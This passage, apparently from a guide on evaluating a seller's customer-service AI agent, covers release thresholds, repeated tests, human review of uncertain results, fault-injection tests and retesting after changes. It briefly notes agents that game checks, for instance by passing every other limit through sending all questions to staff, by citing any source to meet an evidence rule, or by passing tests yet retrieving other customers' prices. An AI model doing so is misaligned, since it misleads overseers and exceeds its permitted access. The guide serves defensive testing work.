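Without the last limit, an agent could meet all the others by sending every question to staff. Song suggests basing it on how many conversations staff can handle. If the printer seller's agent receives 3,000 answerable questions a day and staff have time for 150 more conversations, the limit is 5 per cent.

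An agent that passes every test may still take prohibited actions, so the seller should also block those actions in software, for instance by preventing the agent from retrieving other customers' prices.

Song also requires an agent to pass the same test several times in a row. To have a 95 per cent chance of passing five independent attempts, an agent needs about a 99 per cent chance of passing each one.

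The rule should also cover results that are too uncertain to show whether the agent is ready for release. *AgentAssay* (2026) sends these to a person instead of releasing or blocking the agent automatically. For example, one wrong price in 300 questions is too uncertain because the true error rate could still be above the 1 per cent limit. The seller should then test the agent on more questions, and decide how many before looking at the new results.

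Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, tried a three-way rule on 38 test runs of a marketing assistant. The rule released a version that met all five thresholds, rejected one that fell below 70 per cent of any threshold, and held the rest for review. Two early versions scored low enough to be rejected, and both would have passed without the requirement to cite evidence. But an answer could meet that requirement by citing any source, including the outdated 169-euro page. The 70 per cent rule is also too lenient for serious errors. The safety threshold was 95 per cent, so a version that failed 30 per cent of its safety tests would have been held for review instead of rejected.

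A seller can test its release rule by damaging the agent on purpose. In *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026), researchers removed important safety instructions from the prompt of a system that handles customer-service tickets. The share of answers that followed policy fell by 97 percentage points, and their release rule blocked the release. It also blocked a milder change that lowered the share by eight points. The printer seller could remove the catalogue from the agent's sources, leave the old web page in place and check that the price tests fail.

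### Retesting after each change

A supplier may withdraw a model, an employee may edit the FAQ, and a prompt change that fixes one answer may break another. Song treats even a forced change of model as a new release that needs testing. For everyday changes, Song suggests a quick run of 5 to 15 per cent of the tests, including every safety test and a test for every failure the team has already fixed, followed by the full set before release.

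| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| A price in the catalogue | Questions about that price, with the new expected answer |
| An FAQ entry | Questions about that entry and any related rules |
| The prompt | The quick run after each edit, then the full set |
| The language model | The full set, with new human labels to check the judge |
| The judge | No new answers needed, but the new judge must rescore those of the old version too |

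Song also recommends hiding some tests from the people who write the prompts. If someone has to read a hidden test to repair a fault, the team moves it to the ordinary set and adds a new hidden test. Otherwise, the team may gradually adapt the prompt to the test questions without improving the answers to other questions.

To compare two versions, the seller should give both the same questions and look at those that only one answered correctly. Suppose a new prompt corrects nine wrong prices but introduces two new ones. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 6.5 per cent of the time, so the improvement is likely but not certain. The two new errors need attention either way, especially if they concern products that customers order in bulk.
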